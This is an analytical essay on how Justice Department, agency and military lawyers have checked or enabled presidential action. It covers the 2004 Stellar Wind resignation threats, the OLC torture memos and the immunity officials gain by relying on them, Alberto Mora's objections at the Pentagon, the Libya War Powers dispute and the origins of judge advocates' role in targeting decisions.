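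Mueller never had to send his letter. Bush spoke to Comey alone after that morning's threat briefing, and Comey got the impression that the president did not fully know about the department's concerns. Comey told him that White House staff had known about them for weeks. Bush said that he needed the programme only until 6 May, and would shut it down if Congress had not amended FISA by then. Bush then met Mueller, who told him that he was considering resigning and that a presidential order alone could not ensure that the FBI was acting legally. Bush told Mueller to work through the legal problems with Comey and the other officials so that the FBI could lawfully continue to take part.

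Comey decided the same day not to pull the FBI out. According to a one-page memo from Goldsmith, this was because the president had determined that the programme was lawful, and his determination bound Comey and the rest of the executive branch. The objectors accepted that the override was valid, even though several were ready to resign over it.

### What Bush gave up and what he kept

On 16 March Comey advised the White House in writing that the department still could not find a legal basis for some of the surveillance activities, and that those activities should stop immediately. Gonzales replied that evening that Bush had already settled the law "definitively for the Executive Branch". The next day Bush decided to change the program anyway. He signed a modification on 19 March, and Gonzales certified it.

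The government blacked out the description of this modification in the classified report's summary. Bush most likely gave up the bulk collection of internet metadata, since this was the first part of the programme the government took to the surveillance court.

On 14 July 2004 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the court's presiding judge, authorised bulk internet-metadata collection for 90 days. She relied on FISA's rules for pen registers, devices that record the addressing information of communications but not their content. Before searching the data for an internet address, the NSA needed a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the address was connected to a target. It could not base that suspicion solely on activities the First Amendment protects, and it had to log each use of the database.

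Officials considered the order a great success because it gave the government all the authority it had sought for this collection. The NSA later broke some of the limits it had proposed, but Kollar-Kotelly let the collection continue on similar terms. If collecting internet metadata was what Bush gave up, he regained it in about four months, but under a judge's supervision.

Bush continued to intercept al-Qaeda's communications without a court order after the dispute, though people sometimes remember it as the moment when government lawyers stopped warrantless wiretapping. Goldsmith and Philbin supported this surveillance in a 108-page opinion on 6 May 2004, which relied mainly on the authorisation of military force. As a fallback, Goldsmith argued that FISA would be unconstitutional if it prevented the surveillance in wartime, which was fairly close to Yoo's position.

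The Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The surveillance court began supervising the collection of telephone metadata in May 2006, largely because of events outside the government, and the interception of content in January 2007. Congress amended FISA in 2008. The inspectors general concluded that the new law gave the government even broader authority to intercept international communications than the parts of Bush's authorisations covering the activities he publicly acknowledged.

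### Why Bush gave way

The legal argument explains what Bush gave up, since he stopped or changed the activities that the department considered unsupported and kept the ones it was prepared to defend. But it doesn't explain the timing very well. Gonzales and Addington had heard the department's specific objections by 6 March and rejected them, and Gonzales still rejected them the night before Bush changed course. The argument may have carried more weight once Bush heard it directly from Comey, especially if his staff had kept it from him.

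The missing signature didn't stop the programme either. When Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would carry on without the Justice Department's certification, Hayden called it a "tough question" but agreed to continue. He told the inspector general that the congressional leaders had supported continuing, that the department had approved the programme for two and a half years, and that the NSA general counsel's office considered it legal. The general counsel had never been allowed to read the opinions behind the department's approval. Hayden was unsure how long the NSA could go on without the certification.

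Mueller was less willing to go on without the attorney general's signature. In his letter he cited the plain language of FISA and the lack of any clarification from the attorney general, so he had both the legal argument and the missing signature as reasons to withdraw the FBI and resign.

The threat of resignations is the most convincing explanation for when Bush retreated. The Justice Department's inspector general gave the same explanation, writing that the White House agreed to modify the programme when it faced the prospect of losing the attorney general, his deputy, the FBI director and other senior officials. Card had heard rumours of mass resignations on the night of 10 March, and Bush still reauthorised the programme the next morning. But on 12 March Bush heard of the threat from Mueller in person, and within a week he had backed down.

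Bush was also running for re-election that November. So many departures at once would have been very hard to explain without exposing the programme. This probably mattered to him, but that is an inference. Card and Addington did not give interviews to the inspectors general, and when investigators asked Gonzales why he had signed the authorisation without the department's support, he declined to answer on the advice of a White House lawyer.

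The companies' need for legal cover is harder to assess. Gonzales thought the attorney general's approval mattered to them, and the surveillance court later gave them stronger cover because it could order them to help. Their need for cover may be one reason the White House wanted Ashcroft's signature so badly. But Comey, Mueller and Hayden, in their accounts of the crucial days, describe pressure on Bush from the Justice Department and the FBI, and don't mention a company refusing to cooperate.

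The dispute is good evidence that senior officials can force a president to change a secret programme if they are prepared to resign. It is much weaker evidence that the Office of Legal Counsel can stop a programme by declaring it unlawful, since Bush overrode the office and Goldsmith agreed that the override was binding.

The objection also came late, and it depended on who the White House allowed to know about the programme. Ashcroft had already certified the programme about 20 times by December 2003, when he received OLC's preliminary findings. Addington told Philbin he would have been "fine" with keeping Goldsmith out, but relented after Philbin argued that a new opinion would lack credibility unless Goldsmith signed it as head of OLC. Even a lawyer with access might well not have objected. Goldsmith thought ninety-nine out of a hundred lawyers in Philbin's position would have relied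 on Yoo's opinions.

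## How did internal review approve torture, and what did approval protect?

In August 2002, nineteen months before its lawyers objected to parts of Stellar Wind, OLC told the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. The office that might have objected had approved, so the president did not have to override anyone.

The CIA had asked OLC that April what the federal torture statute allowed. It wanted to interrogate Abu Zubaydah, a newly captured prisoner whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members, and it later asked OLC to approve specific techniques. On 1 August Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed two memos in reply. The first interpreted the statute and went to Gonzales at the White House. In the second, which was classified, Bybee advised John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, on the techniques. This chronology comes from *Memorandum of Decision Regarding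 the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010) by David Margolis, the Justice Department official who later decided whether the lawyers should face discipline. John Yoo, who had also written the early opinions supporting Stellar Wind, drafted most of the first memo.

### How the first memo narrowed the law

The statute makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority to torture a prisoner outside the United States. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or death if the victim dies. Congress defined torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering", but did not define "severe".

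Bybee (2002), in *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, started with dictionaries, which mostly described severe pain as hard to endure. He then looked for the phrase "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law and found it in statutes about health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms so bad, "including severe pain", that a sensible person would expect serious harm, such as organ failure, without prompt treatment. Bybee concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a grave injury involving "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

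For purely mental suffering to count as torture, he required significant harm that lasted a long time, perhaps months or years. The harm also had to result from one of four causes Congress had listed, such as a threat of imminent death.

Bybee also read "specifically intended" narrowly. An interrogator who knew that he would cause severe pain would not be guilty unless causing it was his precise objective. Bybee said this was true "as a theoretical matter" and warned that a jury would probably infer the intent from the knowledge. But he also advised that an interrogator had a complete defence if he honestly believed he would cause no prolonged mental harm, and could show his good faith by consulting experts or reading the professional literature. Bybee supported this with a Supreme Court footnote about defendants who rely on a lawyer's advice. The memo therefore gave any official who received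 it some evidence for this defence.

The rest of the memo dealt with interrogators who might break the law even on this reading. Bybee argued that the statute should not apply to interrogations of enemy fighters that the president ordered as commander in chief, because courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional problems. If Congress had clearly meant the statute to apply, he argued, it was unconstitutional to that extent, since Congress could no more regulate these interrogations than direct troops on a battlefield. He added that the Justice Department could not prosecute officials who were carrying out the president's wartime powers. To support this, he stretched a 1984 OLC opinion that prosecutors could not charge an official with contempt of Congress for asserting executive privilege on the president's behalf.

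Finally, Bybee suggested that an interrogator who was prosecuted might plead self-defence or necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have had to overcome the definition of pain, the intent requirement, the president's war powers and these two defences.

### The listed techniques

In the second memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative*, Bybee approved ten techniques for use on Zubaydah. Interrogators could grab him, slap his face, push him into a wall, keep him awake, force him into painful positions, or shut him in a cramped box, possibly with insects. The harshest technique was waterboarding, in which interrogators tie a prisoner down and pour water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning.

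Bybee accepted that waterboarding amounted to a threat of imminent death, one of the four causes of prolonged mental harm listed in the statute. But he relied on the CIA's account of the facts and concluded that waterboarding would not cause such harm, so it was not torture. That conclusion depended mostly on the first memo's narrow reading of the statute.

On the same day, Yoo sent Gonzales a third document, a letter (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002) advising that interrogators who complied with the statute would also comply with the UN Convention Against Torture, because the United States had attached its own definition of torture when it ratified the treaty. He added that, in any event, no international court could review US conduct under the convention. Gonzales had also asked about the International Criminal Court. Yoo thought it had no jurisdiction, but could not rule out action by a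 "rogue prosecutor". The White House evidently wanted to know who might prosecute the interrogators as well as what the law required. The 2004 principles, written by former OLC lawyers, treat the absence of a court as a reason for the office to be more careful, whereas Yoo offered it as extra reassurance.

Very few people could have corrected any of this, because the memos were secret. OLC published its selected opinions from 2002 only in 2012. That volume, Office of Legal Counsel (2012), includes advice on disaster aid for a Seattle school and on the printing of government publications, but it omits both torture memos.

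In March 2003 Yoo repeated the first memo almost word for word in a new opinion for the Defense Department. At the time, the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, and senior military lawyers were objecting to harsh interrogation.

### The errors and the defence

After the first memo leaked, other lawyers attacked it as bad legal work as well as bad policy. A commentator in AlterNet's *A Change of Heart* (2005) compared it to the work of an overzealous young law firm associate whose boss had asked for any argument that might keep a client out of prison.

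The most notorious error was Bybee's use of health-benefit statutes to set a minimum level of pain for torture. The Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates misconduct by Justice Department lawyers, called his reliance on them unreasonable because they do not define or explain severe pain. The statutes list severe pain as one symptom that should send a person to hospital. They do not suggest that pain is severe only when an organ is failing, and someone with a kidney stone or a bad burn may be in severe pain without organ failure.

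His treatment of necessity was also awkward. In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court stopped the security service from using several harsh methods but allowed that an officer might plead necessity. Bybee inferred from this allowance that the court could not have considered the methods torture, because the UN convention forbids using exceptional circumstances to justify torture. Yet he also advised that necessity might justify Americans in violating the torture statute. A neutral adviser would have pointed out the tension between these positions, though they are not strictly contradictory, since Congress could have left the treaty's rule out of the criminal law.

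Some of OPR's criticisms were weaker. It faulted the memo for omitting that four of seventeen judges had dissented when the European Court of Human Rights held that certain British interrogation methods were not torture. Margolis doubted that this was a fair complaint about a secret memo for a handful of readers. OPR had also claimed in its early drafts that lawyers could not interpret a phrase by looking at an unrelated statute. Yoo and Bybee pointed out that the Supreme Court had done that in the case they cited. In its final report, OPR conceded that the technique was legitimate but still thought they had used it badly.

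Yoo and Bybee also denied that it was sinister to know what answer the CIA wanted. They argued that lawyers nearly always know this, and that even the 2004 principles call for OLC to help an administration pursue its goals within the law. Michael Mukasey, George W. Bush's last attorney general, and his deputy, Mark Filip, agreed that the memos contained errors but thought OPR had ignored the circumstances. The lawyers were working less than a year after the September 11 attacks, when officials feared another one, and they did not have the years of commentary that followed.

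That is a reasonable explanation for a rushed memo, but it is less convincing for Yoo's 2003 opinion, because he had about six more months and repeated the analysis anyway. None of the lawyers told OPR that they had lacked time. The health-benefit and necessity arguments also both made it easier to approve the techniques, which one would not expect from haste alone.

### Withdrawal, replacement and renewal

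The Wall Street Journal described the administration's legal arguments on 7 June 2004, and the next day The Washington Post reported that it had obtained the first memo. Goldsmith withdrew the memo that month. In *Golden Shields*, the legal-ethics scholar Wendel says Goldsmith did so because the arguments were too weak to count as a good-faith account of the law.

The leak was probably not Goldsmith's only reason for withdrawing the first memo. In December 2003, before the public knew about that memo or Yoo's opinion, he had told the Defense Department to stop relying on the opinion. But the first memo had stood for 22 months by the time he withdrew it, and OLC did not withdraw the second memo, which approved the techniques.

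Goldsmith left soon afterwards, and Daniel Levin became OLC's acting head. On 6 August 2004 Levin told the CIA in a letter that it could lawfully use the waterboard on another prisoner, although he called this "a close and difficult question" (Office of Legal Counsel, 2004). Interrogators could hold at most two sessions a day, of two hours each, and apply water for no more than 20 minutes a day in total, on up to 15 days in a 30-day period. Levin noted that these limits were consistent with Bybee's second memo, which he was evidently still treating as sound. The CIA's inspector general had reported that May that interrogators' earlier use of the waterboard differed from what OLC had approved. On 26 August Levin approved four more techniques at the CIA's request: dietary manipulation, nudity, water dousing and abdominal slaps.

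On 30 December, Levin finished the public replacement for the first memo, the Justice Department's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). He opened it by calling torture "abhorrent", and he rejected the comparison with organ failure. He also distinguished severe physical suffering from severe physical pain, so an interrogator could commit torture by inflicting either.

Levin was more cautious about the sections on the president's war powers and on the defences to prosecution. He removed them, calling them "unnecessary" because Bush had directed that Americans not engage in torture, but he did not say they were wrong. A future lawyer could therefore argue again, without contradicting Levin, that Congress cannot stop a president from ordering torture in wartime.

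Levin wrote in footnote 8 that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees, including the classified approvals, and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards. Newspaper readers would have learned from the replacement opinion that OLC had repudiated its notorious definition of torture, but they would have needed to read the footnotes closely to realise that everything OLC had approved was still approved.

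Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, made this explicit in secret memos. On 10 May 2005 he signed one approving the CIA's techniques individually, including waterboarding, and another approving their use in combination. On 16 May he issued his *Best Practices* memo. On 30 May, in a third secret memo, he concluded that the programme did not violate the treaty's separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. OPR later reviewed Bradbury's interrogation memos and, according to Margolis, did not find misconduct or even poor judgement.

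OLC corrected its reasoning but kept its conclusion. This is more troubling because the conclusion did not follow as easily from a fair reading of the law; Levin himself thought the waterboard was a close question. The earlier approvals, and the prisoners' treatment under them, very likely influenced lawyers who now had to decide whether their colleagues had authorised a crime. A court that found the techniques unlawful could have ordered the CIA to stop. When OLC found its own memo indefensible, it wrote a better one, which gave the CIA firmer legal support for much the same programme.

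Goldsmith's withdrawal of his own office's advice still matters because few institutions do this willingly, and he did it while serving the president who had benefited from the advice. But he could correct only the opinions he got to, and his successors could still approve the same conduct on other grounds.

### The misconduct inquiry

OPR opened its investigation in October 2004 after a request from Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman. It did not send a draft report to the attorney general until 23 December 2008, less than a month before Bush left office, and it planned to publish the findings on 12 January. Mukasey and Filip objected that they had far too little time to check a classified report of nearly 200 pages. OPR then let Yoo and Bybee respond and issued its final report on 29 July 2009, under Barack Obama.

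OPR concluded that both men had violated a duty to exercise independent judgement and give "thorough, objective, and candid legal advice". It found that Yoo had done so intentionally in five documents, including both August 2002 memos and his opinion for the Defense Department, and that Bybee had acted recklessly in signing the two memos. OPR intended to refer its findings to the men's state bars, which could have ended their legal careers.

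On 5 January 2010, Margolis, who had been reviewing OPR's reports for nearly seventeen years, refused to adopt its findings. He stressed that he was not endorsing the memos. He objected mainly that OPR's own rules define misconduct as the violation of a "known, unambiguous obligation", and he did not think OPR had identified such an obligation.

OPR had assembled its standard from general bar rules on competence and candour, Bradbury's *Best Practices* memo and the former OLC lawyers' 2004 principles. The last two did not exist in 2002. Margolis also thought OPR was wrong to treat best practice as the minimum a lawyer must do to avoid punishment. OPR had also kept changing its approach. It had not applied its own definition of misconduct in either of its first two drafts, and it had dropped a five-part test for candid advice after Bybee complained that OPR had invented it.

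These are serious problems with the report, and a bar authority might well have rejected it for the same reasons. But under Margolis's reasoning, the unresolved argument about OLC's role helped to protect its lawyers. He quoted Goldsmith, who had told the investigators that even former heads of OLC disagreed about how neutral its advice should be. OPR could hardly show that Yoo had violated an unambiguous duty of neutrality when the profession had not agreed that he had one.

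The standards that OLC has written since then might make a future case slightly easier, but probably not easy, because they are still best practices. Wendel thinks the torture memos fell far outside the mainstream of legal opinion, but he finds little basis in the professional rules for disciplining the lawyers who wrote them. He would rely on professional craft, the office's traditions and lawyers' concern for their reputations, all of which existed in 2002.

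### Immunity by advice

The memos gave the interrogators immunity by advice, the practical protection from prosecution that officials get by relying on an OLC opinion. This protection was more valuable than the legal analysis. Rizzo, who received the memos at the CIA, called such advice a "golden shield" and regarded it as the executive branch's equivalent of a Supreme Court opinion. Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*, compares the immunity to a pardon that officials receive before they act, and traces it to three sources.

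The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) interprets law using power delegated by the president. While an OLC opinion approving certain conduct stands, the executive branch's official position is that the conduct is lawful, and the prosecutors who would have to bring a case belong to that branch.

The next is a rule of criminal law called entrapment by estoppel. Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but it violates due process for the government to assure someone that an act is legal and then punish him for it. Wendel sets out the version that the federal appeals court for the western states uses. An interrogator facing trial for waterboarding Zubaydah would have to show that:

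- the official who gave the advice had the authority to give it;
- that official knew all the relevant facts;
- the official told him that the conduct was permissible;
- he relied on what the official told him; and
- his reliance was reasonable.

Wendel argues that the last requirement usually does not defeat the defence, even when an opinion is as weak as Bybee's. The court asks whether a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice without further inquiry. An interrogator or a helicopter pilot is not in a position to judge the Justice Department's reasoning, so he can rely on the fact that it issued an opinion, unless the circumstances should have made him suspicious. On this view, a bad opinion protects him about as well as a good one. It also seems to follow that people who relied on the first memo before Goldsmith withdrew it in 2004 kept their protection.

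The third source is restraint between administrations. If an attorney general prosecutes officials for relying on a predecessor's opinions, OLC's current opinions become less valuable, because officials will wonder whether the next administration will prosecute them. Goldsmith says they might then stop asking for advice, which would hurt overall compliance with the law.

Eric Holder's decision shows how strong this restraint can be. Before he became Obama's attorney general, Holder condemned the CIA programme as "excessive and unlawful" and called for a "reckoning". At his confirmation hearing he agreed that waterboarding was unlawful. But when he later ordered an investigation of the interrogations, he said the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the scope of OLC's guidance. He never explained the decision, and the investigation ended in 2012 without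 charges.

The protection has limits. Holder's promise did not cover interrogators who went beyond what OLC had approved, and an official who hid important facts from OLC would fail the second part of the estoppel test. Michael Dreeben, a lawyer for the special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the rule might not protect someone who had colluded or conspired to obtain the advice, if that was itself a crime, though he did not think this was a realistic prospect. Courts have little chance to explore such limits because the Justice Department rarely brings a case. An OLC opinion also doesn't bind foreign or international prosecutors, and OLC's approval did not save the CIA from years of public criticism.

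The restraint that administrations show in prosecuting their predecessors' officials is only a custom. Writing about a classified OLC opinion that apparently approved military strikes on suspected drug boats, Goldsmith doubts that the custom will survive Trump's second term intact. A new administration might decide that Trump's officials had respected legal norms too little to deserve the benefit of this one. Even then, entrapment by estoppel would make convictions difficult, and Goldsmith expects Trump to pardon hundreds or possibly thousands of people in advance.

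The best argument for giving officials immunity when they rely on legal advice is that they will not bring doubtful plans to a lawyer whose approval does not protect them. This is persuasive as long as the lawyer sometimes refuses. If officials know they will get the answer they want, asking for advice does little to keep them within the law and makes them harder to punish for breaking it.

It would be difficult to keep OLC's power to stop unlawful plans while removing its power to protect the people who carry them out. Both powers exist because the rest of the executive branch treats OLC's answer as settling the question. Goldsmith notes that White Houses planning something close to a crime have preferred a supportive Justice Department opinion even to the president's own legal determination, which formally ranks above it. Making OLC's objections harder to ignore would also make its approval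 more valuable to an official planning something illegal.

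## What can an agency's general counsel stop?

An agency's general counsel is much easier to ignore than the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). A general counsel can warn the head of the agency, decline to endorse a plan, or ask OLC to answer the legal question. But the general counsel has no formal power to stop the agency head from going ahead anyway. If OLC disagrees with the general counsel, the agency has to follow OLC.

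Morrison (2011), in *Libya, “Hostilities,” the Office of Legal Counsel*, thinks it is acceptable for agency general counsels, unlike OLC, to look for the best professionally responsible defence of whatever their client wants to do. This arguably makes a general counsel's objection more striking, since it often comes from a lawyer who was trying to find a way to say yes.

### The interagency lawyers' group

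Military operations tend to raise legal questions for several agencies, and those agencies' top lawyers usually work on them together. Two former executive branch lawyers describe the procedure in Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight* (2025). The president asks the relevant military command for a plan. The legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and military policy, then convenes senior lawyers from the Defense, State and Justice Departments, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, also takes part.

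State's lawyers usually lead on questions of international law, such as whether the United States has a valid claim of self-defence and whether the force would be necessary and proportionate. They also work with the Defense Department's general counsel on war powers, while Justice leads on the Constitution. If the lawyers agree, they record their conclusions and plan any legally required notices to Congress. The operation can then go ahead without a formal OLC opinion.

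*National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (Hathaway, 2021), which draws on interviews with former national security lawyers from four administrations, concludes that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was never the central actor in national security law. Hathaway thinks OLC has become even less central since the torture memos, partly because its opinions often become public when the White House would rather they didn't. An informal group of administration lawyers produces less that could be published. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration's lawyers settled the legality of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden without the Justice Department. Attorney General Eric Holder heard about the raid only the day before.

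Informal review has also spread beyond this group. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan 2017) describes a general shift from formal OLC opinions to a looser process that mixes lawyers with policymakers and political leaders. According to Renan, the questions that move into this process are the ones that matter most to the president and the public.

Hathaway calls the group's process consensus-driven, so a general counsel who holds out can presumably delay a plan or get it changed. But the White House decides whom to consult. In 2025, according to press reports that Just Security cites, the administration excluded Pentagon lawyers from any meaningful review of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

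### Alberto Mora and the unsigned memo

Alberto Mora was the Navy's general counsel, one of the civilian lawyers who head the services' legal offices. He ranked below William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. The Navy ran the base at Guantanamo Bay, but the interrogators there did not report to it, so Mora had no official responsibility for what they did. Most of what follows comes from his account, a memo to the Navy's inspector general that became the Department of the Navy's *Statement for the Record* (2004).

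On 17 December 2002 the head of the Navy's criminal investigators told Mora that his agents had reported military interrogators abusing prisoners. Two days later Steven Morello, the Army's general counsel, showed Mora a memo that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had signed on 2 December. Rumsfeld had approved stress positions, hooding, isolation, deprivation of light and sound, and the use of prisoners' phobias, such as a fear of dogs. In a note on the memo, he said that he stood for eight to ten hours a day and asked why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four.

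The staff judge advocate of the interrogators' own task force had written the legal brief supporting the request. Morello said that his office had "tried to stop it" and that someone had advised the office not to question the decision further.

Mora thought the brief was incompetent and that some of the techniques could amount to torture. He told Haynes so on 20 December. Haynes disagreed about torture but promised to consider Mora's objections. Mora assumed that Rumsfeld had approved the techniques through an oversight and would soon correct it, and he went on holiday. When he got back, he learned that the abuse was continuing.

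He then looked for allies. On 9 January he gave Haynes a draft legal memo by the Navy's judge advocates and warned him that Rumsfeld could lose his job over the policy. The next day, at a meeting Haynes arranged, he explained his objections to the other services' general counsels and the senior judge advocates. Haynes called that afternoon to say that Rumsfeld had heard about his concerns and might change the policy the following week.

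On 15 January Mora sent Haynes an unsigned memo that described most of the harsher techniques as cruel and unusual treatment at least, and torture at worst. Mora said he would sign it late that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld was suspending the techniques. Later that day Haynes handed the memo back and said that Rumsfeld was suspending them, and Mora never signed it.

The threat probably affected the timing, although Haynes had hinted at changes five days earlier. Mora does not say why his signature would have mattered so much, but the likely reason is that a signed memo would have proved that a senior Pentagon lawyer had told the department in writing that its policy was illegal. Mora had already warned Haynes that defence lawyers would find Rumsfeld's memo and call him as a witness.

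### How OLC's draft displaced the objections

Two days after the suspension, Rumsfeld set up a working group under Mary Walker, the Air Force's general counsel, to recommend which techniques to allow. Its members soon learned that an OLC memo would serve as their "definitive guidance" on the law. Mora, who until then had been attacking a brief by a lieutenant colonel, now had to argue against OLC.

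He thought OLC's draft reached almost the same conclusions as the earlier brief but was more dangerous, because it was more sophisticated and OLC opinions are binding. The Navy's senior civilian and military lawyers agreed with him that the draft's legal analysis was badly wrong. In February and March 2003, the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, or their deputies, wrote their own memos objecting to OLC's approach. They warned, among other things, that the harsher techniques could expose American personnel to prosecution.

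None of this changed the group's legal analysis. The group's leaders began to reject contributions that did not conform to OLC's draft. When Mora's representative tried to add a discussion of the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, Walker objected. Mora told Walker that OLC's draft was "fundamentally in error", and she replied that she disagreed and believed Haynes did too.

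On 6 February Mora met John Yoo, the draft's main author, and asked whether the president could order torture. Yoo said yes. He told Mora that the contrary view was a policy the administration might want to discuss, but not the law. Mora asked where he could have that discussion, and Yoo said he didn't know.

Mora planned to record his disagreement when the final report came to him for approval. But nobody sent it to him, and he assumed the group had never finished it. In May 2004 he heard the report mentioned in televised hearings, called the Air Force, and learned that the group had finished it a year earlier and that the commander at Guantanamo had been briefed on it.

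Mora lost the argument about what the law allowed, but he may have helped to change what interrogators could do at Guantanamo. He believed that the techniques Rumsfeld authorised after January 2003 were lawful, and the Navy's investigators told him that reports of abuse there had stopped. His confidence deserves some caution, however, because he did not know until May 2004 that Rumsfeld had issued new guidance in April 2003.

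Congress later tried to protect the judge advocates. It prohibited Defense Department officials from interfering with their independent legal advice and raised the rank of the most senior judge advocates.

### Libya and the sixty-day limit

In the dispute over air strikes on Libya, a general counsel lost even though OLC agreed with him. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after sixty days unless Congress authorises them to stay. Barack Obama began the strikes on 19 March 2011, and OLC advised that he could do so without asking Congress first. The sixty days ran out on 20 May, and Congress had made clear that it would not vote for an authorisation.

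Goldsmith (2018), in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the “Best View”*, recounts what happened next, relying largely on a book by the journalist Charlie Savage. Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, implied that the strikes could not lawfully continue after 20 May. He thought the administration would have a stronger case if American forces stopped firing and provided only refuelling and surveillance. Caroline Krass, OLC's acting head, appeared to agree, as did the NSC's top lawyer. Holder joined the debate late and backed OLC.

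White House counsel Bob Bauer, State Department legal adviser Harold Koh and their staffs developed a different reading. They argued that the bombing did not necessarily count as "hostilities" because it was limited, put American troops in little danger, and was unlike the Vietnam-style involvement Congress had in mind in 1973. Obama accepted this and continued the strikes. Yet according to a June press report that Morrison quotes, American aircraft had hit Libyan air defences about 60 times since NATO took command of the operation, and drones had fired missiles about 30 times.

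The way the White House collected the lawyers' views also made it easier for Obama to reject OLC's. Press accounts say the White House told the agencies to send their views to Bauer instead of OLC, and Bauer passed them to the president. OLC's view reached Obama as one opinion among several. Morrison warned that these accounts rested on leaks and might be incomplete. A White House spokesman said there had been "a full airing of views", according to Truthout's *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*.

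### Finding a lawyer who agrees

Mora succeeded before the question had risen far in the hierarchy and before he had signed his objection. Only a weak brief supported the techniques, and Rumsfeld could drop them without admitting that a senior lawyer had called them illegal. A few weeks later, once OLC's draft was available, the same objection failed even though more lawyers supported it. Anyone at the Pentagon who wanted to go ahead could now point to a more authoritative lawyer who had said yes.

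The lawyers who supported Obama's position on Libya did not outrank those who opposed it. Neither Koh nor Bauer could bind the Defense Department. In *Fateful Lawyering in the Trump Administration*, a 2025 conversation with Goldsmith, Bauer explained that the White House counsel is on the president's staff and has no authority to impose legal interpretations on agencies. But Obama could bind the whole executive branch, and he needed only a respectable argument for doing what he wanted. A cabinet secretary who gets an unwelcome answer from OLC cannot override it by adopting another lawyer's argument.

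The White House may also have found it easier to proceed without OLC's approval because the War Powers Resolution carries no criminal penalty. Goldsmith points out that the same White House sought a formal OLC opinion before it targeted an American citizen abroad, a plan that raised questions under criminal statutes. In that case, officials needed protection that only the Justice Department can provide. Justice Department and FBI leaders had also threatened to resign over surveillance in 2004, but nobody appears to have done so over Libya.

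Two cases are too few to show how often general counsels succeed. Pearlstein (2022) finds in *Lawyering the Presidency* that lawyers who insist on legal limits can sometimes constrain policymakers who would rather avoid them. Mora's first month is a good example.

### May a president choose among reasonable readings?

Bauer himself later made a serious defence of Obama's choice. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer 2018) argues that in a national security crisis a president should be able to act on any reasonable, good-faith reading of the law, even if OLC prefers a different one. Good lawyers often disagree about which reading is best, and Bauer suspects that many of these disagreements are really about policy. He would usually have the White House counsel lead the legal team, and OLC would give its view but not have the presumptive last word.

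Bauer relies partly on history. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt traded destroyers to Britain for military bases, and in 1962 John F. Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine on Cuba. In both cases, lawyers worked under great pressure to justify what the president wanted, and later critics have been fairly forgiving because the stakes were high. In return for this flexibility, Bauer would require the administration to publish its legal position and explain how its lawyers reached it.

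Goldsmith agrees that lawyers struggle to apply a "best view" standard in a crisis. But he doubts that Libya was a crisis, because it posed no threat to the United States and the fear of a massacre that had prompted the intervention had faded by May. He adds that judges are unlikely to rule on most of the questions Bauer has in mind, and that Bauer does not explain why a president who follows one reading of the law when a better one exists is still obeying it.

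Morrison's objection is more practical. If presidents routinely prefer an agency's reading to OLC's, OLC will probably start tilting its advice towards what presidents want, to stay relevant. Its approval would then be worth less to them, since everyone would assume that they cite OLC only when it agrees. He would still let a president overrule OLC in rare cases, for instance where OLC thinks the question is extremely close.

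Obama partly met Bauer's condition. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) defended the administration's reading before a Senate committee on 28 June, more than five weeks after the deadline. But the public learned from the press, not the White House, that OLC and Johnson had disagreed with that reading. The Pentagon did much worse in 2003, when even the Navy's general counsel did not see the final report. Goldsmith notes that in the earlier crises Bauer studied, no administration candidly explained how its lawyers had reached their decision.

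## What power do military lawyers have over targeting decisions?

The lawyers in the Libya dispute disagreed about whether the bombing could continue at all. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, usually handle narrower questions, such as whether a pilot may bomb a particular warehouse that night. They often sit in the operations centre while officers choose targets, and federal law protects their freedom to say that a strike would be illegal. But the commander makes the decision and can reject their advice without breaking any rule, although he may be held responsible for the strike itself if it turns out to be a crime.

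### Where the role comes from

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Military lawyers then spent most of their time on courts-martial, claims and other administrative work, and commanders did not routinely consult them about operations. Lieutenant General William Peers, who investigated the massacre for the Army, found that the soldiers had received poor training in the law of war. In 1974 the Defense Department issued a directive that required all the services to teach that law and to report and investigate violations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later told commanders to have lawyers review their war plans and their rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

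Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders. The United States never ratified the treaty, but *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (Maurer, 2025) says its armed forces have long followed this rule. The rule is fairly weak because lawyers only have to be available "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level", and commanders do not have to take their advice.

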